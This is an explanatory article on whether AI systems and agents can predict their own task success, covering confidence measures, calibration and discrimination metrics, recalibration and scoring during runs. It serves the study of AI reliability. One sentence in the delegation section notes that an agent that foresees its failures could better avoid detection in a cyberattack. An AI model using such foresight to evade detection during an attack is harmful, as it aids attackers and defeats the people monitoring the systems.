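# Can AI systems predict whether they will succeed at a task? Calibration and discrimination before, during and after the attempt

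## What is an AI system predicting when it predicts its own success?

In AI research, self-prediction is a system's own estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. The research grew out of work on language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Early work mostly concerned single questions with short answers, while more recent work concerns agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, reading the results and choosing its next action. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to final outcome.

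*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who wants an agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code is written, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%, on the grounds that the error message points to the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the code. Partway through the work, another agent inspects the progress and puts the chance at 78%. Once the patch is complete, a reviewing agent gives 92%. A final reviewer, told to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

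Scoring such numbers requires an outcome label, a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. For software repairs, the label usually comes from tests that the agent can't see. For trivia questions, a program can compare the answer with a reference answer, or another model can judge it if wording varies too much for that. These labels contain errors. When Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had people check 200 automatic grades, they agreed with 195. The other five were correct mathematical answers that a grading program had marked down because of formatting. Grading errors may therefore account for a little of what looks like bad prediction.

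Readers also need the base rate, the share of runs in a data set that succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested three agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding repairs to real software projects, and the agents solved 35%, 27% and 22% of them. Someone who knew only the first agent's success rate would give it a 35% chance on any of these tasks, and a self-prediction is useful if it improves on that guess.

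### Before, during and after

The four estimates in the engineer's example are based on different evidence. In the experiments behind that example, the agent that estimates before the attempt receives the task description and can search and read the code and its version history, but it cannot edit or run anything. Kaddour and colleagues imposed this limit because an agent that could try out a solution might anchor on its half-finished work and stop judging the task itself.

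During the attempt, the estimator also sees the run so far. Kaddour and colleagues took estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, took one after every tool call, with up to 70 calls per task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had the agent give a number from 0 to 100 with each action. The number given with the first action is a borderline case, because every attempt at a given task starts from the same observation, and only the choice of action distinguishes an attempt that will succeed from one that will fail.

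After the attempt, the estimator has the finished patch and a copy of the project with the patch applied. Whether the patch works is already settled, so the estimate is no longer a forecast in the ordinary sense, but the estimator does not have the test results. The bug-hunting reviewer gets the same material at the same point and differs from the estimator only in its instructions.

An estimate intended to precede the attempt can actually follow it. Many recent models produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and on a short programming exercise that reasoning can contain the whole solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero for their single-step exercises. They allowed some models to reason on longer repairs, which hidden reasoning alone cannot complete.

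The studies also differ in which agent estimates success. Barkan and colleagues and Hathidara query the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues use a separate agent built on the same model, so that the available evidence changes from one moment to the next while the model's ability stays fixed. Their reviewer sees the patch as another agent's work and doesn't see the steps that led to it. This is self-prediction in a looser sense, and the two designs may give different results.

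### P(True), P(IK) and P(IS)

When an AI system predicts its own success, it may be predicting at least three things: that a particular answer is correct, that the model can answer a particular question, or that a whole run will reach its goal. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, is the source of the notation for the first two.

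P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. To measure it, the experimenter shows the model a question and a proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and records the probability the model assigns to (A). P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability the model assigns to getting the question right when its answer is sampled at random from its own distribution, rather than to any particular answer being correct. The ground truth for P(IK) is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, so if 20 of 30 are right, the true value is 0.67.

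One of the study's example prompts shows how much P(True) and P(IK) can differ. The question is who the third president of the United States was, and the prompt lists five candidate answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. Jefferson is correct, so a good P(True) is close to 0 for "James Monroe" and close to 1 for "Thomas Jefferson". If those five samples were typical of the model, a good P(IK) for the question would be about 0.4. A high P(IK) also doesn't always indicate knowledge in the everyday sense. In an example that a footnote credits to the researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, and it would be right about three times in four if it picked integers at random.

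Kaddour and colleagues extend the idea to agents with P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | *I*)

Here *I* is the information available when the estimate is made: the task description, the state of the code, part of a run or a finished patch. The example given contrasts recalling the capital of France with fixing a bug through a series of file edits, shell commands and test runs. The meaning of P(IS) depends largely on *I*. When *I* includes only the task, P(IS) is close to an agent's version of P(IK) and describes how often such runs succeed. When *I* includes part of a run, P(IS) is the probability that this particular run will succeed. When *I* includes a finished patch, P(IS) is close to P(True).

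P(IS) also depends on things outside the model, such as tools that fail and web pages that go stale. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that introspection on the model cannot estimate this part of the uncertainty. Confidence in the current step is a poor substitute for P(IS), because an agent may recover from a wrong step, and a sequence of sensible steps may still miss the goal. Hathidara adds that long tasks usually allow many valid routes, so a single step often cannot be definitively judged correct or incorrect, although the final outcome can. He therefore defines his target as the probability that the episode eventually succeeds, given everything up to the present step.

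### Where the number comes from

The simplest source is verbal confidence, which the model states when asked, as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". This works with any model that returns text and requires almost no extra computation, but the results depend on how the experimenter asks. Ghosh and colleagues put the same questions to five small models in three formats (a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lose points) and found that the results barely correlated. In the numeric format, the models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in about 27% of those cases when offered the choice. Barkan and colleagues caution that a stated figure may differ from whatever guides a model's decisions, though in their experiments the figures predicted the decisions well.

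At each position, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. An experimenter with access to these probabilities can use them to measure the model's confidence without relying on what it writes about its confidence. P(True) is one measure of this kind, since it is the probability of a single option. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls such measures implicit and reports that they tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than explicit statements do. Scores summed over a whole text also vary with its length, which is a problem especially for agents, because the length of their texts varies greatly.

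A third approach is to run the model several times on the same question and measure how much the answers agree. Answers usually count as the same if they have the same meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. More samples require more compute, which matters when each sample is an entire run. Agreement is also harder to define for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, and that two identical calls to a service may return different results if the environment has changed in between.

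Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to estimate the probability of success. Probes need little enough compute to run at every step. However, Lin and colleagues found no study in the literature they surveyed of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on long tasks with tools.

Finally, the prediction can come from a separate monitor. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a predictor on successful and failed runs and then apply it to new runs while they are in progress. The monitor's predictions are a useful comparison for the agent's own, although they are not self-predictions. If the monitor does as well as the agent, the agent's privileged position has not made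 its estimate more accurate.

These sources are not interchangeable. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, verbal confidence was nearly uncorrelated with either probes or agreement among samples, though those two were moderately correlated with each other. Their largest model had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the exact figures may not hold for frontier systems. For any claim about a model's "confidence", it is worth checking which measurement produced it.

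### The 2022 Anthropic study

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters can judge their own answers and can tell beforehand which questions they will get right. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers. The models had more difficulty judging their own free-form answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, was mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one also helped.

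For P(IK), the researchers added a small extra output to the network. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained the network to predict the label from the question alone. This worked well on new trivia questions. The largest model had an AUROC of 0.864, meaning that a question it could answer had an 86.4% chance of getting a higher score than one it could not. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

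The predictions were less accurate on new kinds of task. When trained only on trivia, the largest model still ranked arithmetic problems very well (AUROC 0.928), but its probabilities were far off. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.194, and it fell to 0.042 once arithmetic and two other tasks were added to the training set. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text, the model gave uniformly low probabilities whether or not it could do the item. Its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Most errors on unfamiliar tasks were underestimates. On school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, the broader training improved the predictions overall but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

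Kadavath and colleagues also raised a doubt that remains in the field, which is that P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for anyone, and nothing specific to the model. To test this, they took two models of similar ability but different training data and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions only it could answer and 0.408 to those only model B could answer. Model B gave 0.477 to the questions only it could answer and 0.409 to those only A could. The scores therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but the effect was small, at about six percentage points, and most of what the scores captured was probably difficulty.

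The study tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants, and the paper warned that such training would harm calibration. None of its tasks required a model to act, observe the consequences and act again. Its results are a reason to take self-prediction seriously, but they don't show how well an agent can predict whether its own run will succeed.

### Delegation and irreversible actions

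Anyone who hands work to an agent has to decide whether to assign the task, whether to let a run continue, and whether to accept the result. These decisions require what *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls *predictability*. An agent's expressed confidence should indicate its actual performance, so that the user can act on the result, verify it or defer. For finished work, Kaddour and colleagues describe having people review the patches with low estimated chances of success and accepting the rest automatically. If the estimates are poor, bad patches are accepted without review.

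Predicting failure is useful because AI agents fail often. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks, and a failed run may use a lot of time and computation before anyone learns that it failed. An early warning would let the operator stop the run, ask a person for help or switch to another strategy.

Failed attempts can do worse than waste computation. A good estimate after the attempt can keep a faulty patch out of a product, but it cannot reverse a payment or restore a deleted database. Lin and colleagues see the main danger in mistakes that agents make early, confidently and irreversibly, and a confidence score on the final output comes too late to prevent those. Barkan and colleagues write that agents need to recognize when not to act. They also point out that an agent that can predict its failures in advance has greater potential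 for misuse, because a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection.

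## How do calibration and discrimination differ?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the runs it rates at 70% succeed, and the same holds for every other probability it states. With C for the stated confidence and Z for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), perfect calibration means P(Z = 1 | C) = C. Discrimination is the degree to which successful runs receive higher predictions than failed ones, regardless of the exact values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration either.

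### Forecasters A and B

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at five. Forecaster A gives every task a 50% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 95% to each of the five tasks that succeed and 85% to each of the five that fail. B's average prediction is 90% and the success rate is 50%, so B's overconfidence is 40 percentage points, while A's is zero.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of successes, and they then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

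ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of tasks in that bin that succeeded, and conf_b is the average confidence in that bin. All of A's predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 0.5, so A's ECE is 0. B's predictions fall into two bins of five. In the upper bin, the average confidence is 0.95 and every task succeeded, a gap of 0.05. In the lower bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and every task failed, a gap of 0.85. B's ECE is the weighted average of these two gaps, 0.45.

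The Brier score needs no bins. With c for each prediction and z for its outcome, the formula is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

A misses by 0.5 on every task and scores 0.25. B's squared errors are 0.0025 on the successes and 0.7225 on the failures, which average to 0.3625.

The order reverses for discrimination, with B ahead of A. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random success was given a higher prediction than a random failure, counting a tie as half. A's predictions are all the same, so its AUROC is 0.5. B gives every success a higher prediction than every failure, so its AUROC is 1.

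| | A | B | B relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.3625 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column replaces B's 95% with 100% and its 85% with 0%, which makes B's predictions perfect. A's predictions can't be improved this way, because A gives 50% for all ten tasks and that is already the best single number for them. Correcting B requires some earlier predictions with known outcomes, and it works only while B keeps using the two numbers in the same way.

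Which forecaster is better depends on how people use the predictions. A manager with time to check five of the ten tasks would catch every failure by checking the five that B rated lowest, while A's predictions would not help her choose which tasks to check. If she instead accepted every task rated above 80% without checking, she would accept all five failures using B's ratings and no tasks using A's.

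Both patterns occur in research on language models. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated by stating its average accuracy for every question, which gives no information about which answers are wrong. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters separated right from wrong answers well but had a high ECE. Steyvers and Peters found the same pattern in the older GPT-3.5, which was overconfident on multiple-choice questions but had an AUROC of 0.778. Barkan and colleagues report overconfidence and AUROC separately because the two can differ. All their models overestimated their success on 1,140 Python exercises, though most ranked the exercises better than chance.

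### From scores to a ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots two rates as a user lowers the score threshold above which they accept every run. The vertical axis shows the true-positive rate, which is the share of successful runs the user accepts. The horizontal axis shows the false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs the user accepts.

Take six runs with the scores 0.90 (success), 0.80 (success), 0.70 (failure), 0.60 (success), 0.40 (failure) and 0.20 (failure). Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives these points:

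| Accept runs scoring at least | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| (none accepted) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The curve goes up by 1/3 at each success and right by 1/3 at each failure. Each step to the right adds a column of width 1/3 to the area below the curve. The three columns have heights 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 8/9, or about 0.89.

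Counting pairs gives the same figure. Three successes and three failures make nine pairs, and eight are in the right order. The exception is the success at 0.60 paired with the failure at 0.70. The two methods agree because the height of the column at a given failure is the share of successes that the user has already accepted, which are the ones ranked above that failure. Adding up the columns averages this share over all failures, which gives the proportion of success–failure pairs in the right order. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives both forms, with the area as the integral of the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate.

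If a success and a failure have the same score, the user accepts both at once and the curve moves diagonally. A tie counts as half because half of the rectangle that the diagonal crosses lies under the curve. A's curve is a diagonal from corner to corner, with an area of 0.5 under it. B's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

Because each rate is a share within its own group, AUROC does not depend on how many runs succeed. Listing every failure in the example twice would leave AUROC at 8/9, though the base rate would drop from a half to a third and ECE and the Brier score would change. AUROC does depend on which runs are paired. If the runs in a pair come from different tasks, a high AUROC may reflect only knowledge of which tasks are hard.

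### Rescaling and recalibration

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the runs. Applying a strictly increasing function, one that always turns a larger input into a larger output, doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUROC. For example, squaring the six scores above gives 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which keeps the runs in the same order and the AUROC at 8/9. Similarly, B could state 10% and 9% and still have an AUROC of 1.

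*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) uses AUROC rather than ECE or the Brier score. It compares verbal confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, with the rate of agreement among several sampled answers, which was never meant as a probability. ECE and the Brier score depend on the numerical values of these signals, so they would have penalized a signal for its scale even if it separated correct from incorrect answers well.

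Platt scaling repairs the scale. It passes each score s through an S-shaped curve with two constants:

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The analyst chooses a and b so that the new probabilities fit the outcomes of earlier runs as closely as possible, then applies the same two constants to new runs. For B, a = 100 and b = −90 would work. The curve turns 0.95 into 0.993 and 0.85 into 0.007, and ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.007.

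If a is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so AUROC doesn't change. Platt scaling therefore adds no information about which run will fail. It uses the same two constants for every run, so it can't separate two runs that had the same score. For example, it turns A's constant prediction into another constant. B's gain in calibration comes from the recorded outcomes, which show how often runs with each of B's scores succeeded.

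Temperature scaling is a related method that uses a single constant to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, it corrected the overall calibration of every version of a model called Laya. Across the audited systems, right answers still received higher confidence than wrong ones only 80% to 96% of the time. Good overall calibration also doesn't guarantee good calibration on each kind of task. Another system, Jev, had an ECE of 0.020 overall but 0.077 in the subject area where it was worst calibrated, though some of that difference is probably noise because a subject area could have as few as 30 items.

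Recalibration also depends on the new tasks being similar to the old ones. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a predictor on trivia that ranked arithmetic problems very well but gave them badly wrong probabilities. Recalibrating on arithmetic outcomes could have corrected much of the error, but constants fitted to trivia would not have helped.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

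B's Brier score is worse than A's, although B's predictions contain everything a user could want to know about the ten tasks. The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts separates the two. It starts by grouping the runs that received the same prediction. For group k, let f_k be the prediction, o_k the share of runs that succeeded and n_k the number of runs. Let ō be the base rate over all N runs. Then

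Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks and the agent, and it equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

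The formula follows from the squared error within one group. A share o of the runs succeeds and contributes (1 − f)² each, and the rest contribute f² each. The group's mean squared error is therefore o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f², which simplifies to (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaged over the groups, the first term is reliability and the second is the variation in outcomes within groups. This within-group variation equals the total variation (uncertainty) minus the variation between groups (resolution).

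A has one group, with f = o = ō = 0.5, so its reliability and resolution are both 0 and its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.25. For B, reliability is half of 0.05² plus half of 0.85², or 0.3625. Its resolution is 0.25, the highest value possible at this base rate, which exactly cancels the uncertainty. Relabelling B's numbers changes the f's but not the o's, so it can bring reliability to zero without reducing resolution.

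Ghosh and colleagues applied this decomposition to their three confidence signals: a verbal label converted to a probability, a probe, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. They had planned to rank the signals by ECE, expecting agreement to come first, the probe second and verbal confidence last. On the pooled test data the three values were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, too close to support any ranking. These figures also covered different questions for each signal, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 842 questions for which they had all three:

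| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The verbal label is the best signal by ECE, and agreement is the worst. The order reverses by Brier score, because agreement has twice the resolution and its larger calibration error adds little to the score. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Verbal confidence improves on that by about 15% and agreement by about 28%.

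The verbal label had a low ECE for roughly the same reason A did. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, verbal confidence never rose above 0.5 after recalibration and stayed near the base rate for both right and wrong answers. Recalibration removes the error that ECE measures, which also helps explain why the pooled ECEs were so similar. The resolution figures pool ten combinations of differing difficulty, and a signal gains resolution just by being higher on the easy ones. We can therefore be more confident that agreement has better resolution than the verbal label than we can be in the size of either figure. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

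### Bins and tied scores

ECE depends on the number of bins, a choice unrelated to the forecaster. B's ECE is 0.45 with ten bins but 0.40 with five, because its two values then share the bin from 0.8 to 1, where the average confidence is 0.90 and half the tasks succeed. Errors in opposite directions within a bin can even cancel completely. If a forecaster gave 45% to the five successes and 55% to the five failures, every pair would be in the wrong order and AUROC would be 0. ECE would be 0.55 with ten bins but 0 with five, because both values would fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6.

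Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. In a bin with a single run, the success rate can only be 0 or 1, so a well-calibrated prediction of 70% is off by 0.3 or 0.7. If every run had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that always predicted about 70% would have an ECE of about 0.42. Small test sets with many bins therefore make calibration look worse than it is, and more data reduces this error.

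The choice of bins matters more for language models because they mostly answer with a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. For one set of GPT-5.2's predictions on a multiple-choice knowledge test, they report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held the same number of predictions, ECE was 0.051. Bins with equal counts are a common remedy, but when most answers are the same number, they require a rule for dividing identical predictions among several bins.

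Studies use either ten or fifteen bins, with equal widths or equal numbers of predictions, so ECEs are hard to compare between papers. Comparisons within a paper are safer. For example, the rating scales that Dai and Wang tested ranked in the same order for all three numbers of bins.

Clustering affects AUROC by creating ties. If the forecaster in the six-run example had given 90% to the top four runs and 30% to the bottom two, AUROC would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.83. Agreement among samples also produces many ties when there are few samples, because two answers can only match or differ. In Del and colleagues' mathematics tests, the AUROC of agreement rose from about 0.71 with two samples to 0.79 with eight, probably partly because agreement could take more values.

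Ties also limit how high AUROC can be, and published figures can be checked against that limit. In Dai and Wang's results for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 70% of the questions correctly. It stated a confidence of 100 on 69.8% of all the questions and was right on 75% of those. About 58% of its wrong answers therefore had the highest possible score, so no right answer could rank above them. Even if everything else were ranked perfectly, AUROC could not exceed about 0.64, and the same calculation gives lower limits for the other two tests. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for this model, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The clustering of confidence scores is easier to believe, since Ghosh and colleagues found it in other models.

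### How precise is an AUROC?

The precision of an AUROC estimated from a set of runs depends mostly on the number of runs with the rarer outcome. A thousand runs with ten failures provide little evidence about the scores the predictor gives to failures.

DeLong's method is a standard way to compute a confidence interval. For each success, take the share of failures that it outranks. For each failure, take the share of successes that outrank it. Both lists average to the AUROC, and their spread shows how much the result depends on particular runs. The variance of the estimate is

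variance = (variance of the success shares / number of successes) + (variance of the failure shares / number of failures)

In the six-run example, the success shares are 1, 1 and 2/3, and so are the failure shares. Each list has a variance of 0.037, which gives the AUROC a variance of 0.025 and a standard error of 0.157. The 95% interval is 0.89 plus or minus 0.31, which extends from 0.58 to beyond the maximum of 1, so six runs are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. The method can also compare two predictors on the same runs, because it accounts for the fact that a run that is hard for one to rank is often hard for the other.

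Benchmarks for agents are often small enough for this to matter. The weakest of the three agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested solved 22 of 100 tasks. With 22 successes and 78 failures, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, by a common approximation, so the interval would include chance (0.50).

DeLong's method fails when the separation is perfect. All of B's shares equal 1, so their variance is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten tasks can't prove that B will always be right. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws thousands of new data sets at random from the original one, with repetition, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs. It also gives an interval with no width when the separation is perfect. For Jev, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports an AUROC of 0.905 with a bootstrap interval from 0.862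 to 0.943.

A bootstrap interval covers only the variation that its resampling reproduces. Del and colleagues resample a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so their intervals show how much AUROC would change if the model answered the same questions again, not how much it would change on new ones. Even without variation between questions, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 66.4 points with a spread of 7.6 on 60 competition problems, compared with 78.7 and a spread of 1.0 on 1,351 mathematics questions. When a data set has several runs of each task, the analyst should resample whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

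### What meta-d′ adds

Psychologists, who have measured people's confidence in their own answers for over a century, draw the same distinction under other names. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the general tendency to be confident *metacognitive bias* and the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. They recommend AUROC over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy because bias distorts the correlations, but they warn that AUROC tends to rise when the person gets better at the task.

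In the extreme case, a person guesses on every question of a two-choice test. They get half the answers right by luck and have no way to tell which ones. Their AUROC will be 0.5 however good they are at self-assessment. A low AUROC may therefore reflect weak performance on the task rather than weak self-assessment.

Meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") corrects for this with a model from signal detection theory. On each trial, the observer says which of two kinds of stimulus appeared. Each kind produces internal evidence that varies between trials along a bell curve, and the observer's answer depends on which side of a cut-off the evidence falls. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, which measures ability at the task. In this model, an ideal observer is more confident when the evidence is further from the cut-off. Together, d′ and the cut-off determine the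 ideal observer's ROC curve for confidence.

The analyst then works backwards from the observer's actual confidence ratings to find meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that an M-ratio above 1 means the confidence draws on information that did not go into the answer.

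In this model, if d′ is 1 and the cut-off lies halfway between the curves, the observer answers 69% of trials correctly and the best possible AUROC is about 0.66. If d′ is 2, accuracy rises to 84% and the best AUROC to about 0.80. Both observers use all their evidence and have an M-ratio of 1, but anyone comparing their AUROCs would conclude that one was much better at self-assessment.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did at least 10,000 trials on each of three tasks with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. All the M-ratios were above 0.5 and reliably below 1, so the models' confidence reflected much of the available evidence but not all of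 it. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to count as a practical difference, so most of its advantage was in doing the task rather than in judging its own answers.

The correction is valid only if the task has two alternatives and the evidence follows bell curves of the assumed shape. Fleming and Lau also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, which is not the case on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems. Meta-d′ cannot show why confidence loses information, because a noisy signal and a shifting standard for "confident" both lower it. Psychologists now dispute how fully the M-ratio removes the influence of performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, accepts such criticisms but finds no alternative that clearly does better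 on the same tests.

Some research on language models has used these measures where their assumptions don't hold. Dai and Wang report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92, but their formula for meta-d′ takes the share of right answers given with high confidence and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, transforms both, and subtracts the second from the first. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type 2 d′ and advise against using it, because it assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence that cannot occur under the standard model.

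### A measure for open-ended questions

Cacioli (2026) originally used the M-ratio too in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, but withdrew it in a July 2026 revision. The study covers 224,000 answers to factual questions from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its confidence score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Computing d′ requires two alternatives, which an open-ended question doesn't have. If an analyst treats "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 regardless of how the model behaves. An agent's run has no two-way choice either, so the same objection applies to M-ratios for agents.

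Cacioli's replacement divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness, with both measured in bits. The result is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence fully determines correctness, so A would get 0 and B would get 1. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama-3. Gemma-2 was the most accurate of the four models, at 63%, and Llama-3 base was the least accurate, at 48%.

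Earlier versions of the paper reported that, without exception, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. That result came largely from grading errors. The automatic grader marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected right answers inside longer sentences. With corrected grades, the rank correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on a second set of questions, but four models are too few for either figure to mean much, and some grading errors remain. Grading error rates that differ between models can produce a false finding about self-knowledge.

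The new measure and AUROC also ranked the four models' confidence in the same order, from most to least informative. The ranking mattered in practice when Cacioli let each model answer only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for Llama-3 base and by 17 for Gemma-2, though Gemma-2 was still more accurate, at 80% against 74%, because it had started far ahead. Across all four models, the gains followed the same order as the scores on the new measure. Cacioli argues that ECE would have missed this pattern but reports no ECE for the four models, so Ghosh and colleagues' matched comparison is more direct evidence that ECE can favour the less useful signal.

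## How is a prediction scored while the task is still under way?

An agent may state its chances many times during one run, and all of these predictions concern the same event, which is whether the run will reach its goal in the end. Only the evidence changes. The target for a prediction at step t is therefore P(IS) with the prefix of the run, H_t, as the available information. The prefix consists of the task, the agent's actions so far and the results that came back:

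q_t = P(Z = 1 | H_t)

As before, Z is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) interprets q_t as the share of copies that would succeed if the run were copied as it stood at step t and the same agent finished it many times under the same conditions. It therefore depends on the agent, its tools and any limit on the number of steps. During the run, a useful search result raises q_t and a deleted file lowers it.

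An ordinary evaluation doesn't reveal q_t, because each run continues only once. The researcher has a prediction c_t at each step and a single outcome at the end.

### One AUROC per checkpoint

Researchers usually choose several checkpoints, compute a separate AUROC at each, and plot the results against progress. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for research questions that require long web searches. Five open models, each given a search engine and a tool for reading pages, attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. With each call, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. After the attempts ended, another language model judged the final answers.

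The researchers then marked eleven equally spaced points on each run, from start to finish. For the 50% point, they took each run's score at its own halfway mark and computed the AUROC of those scores against the final outcomes. They did this separately for each of the 15 combinations of model and question set, then averaged the 15 values to get one point on the curve. They repeated the calculation at the other ten marks to get the rest of the curve.

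The score at a checkpoint can be the latest number the agent stated or a summary of its numbers so far. Li and colleagues also tried the mean, highest and lowest values so far, and the mean of the last three or five. All of these are legitimate because they use only what came before the checkpoint.

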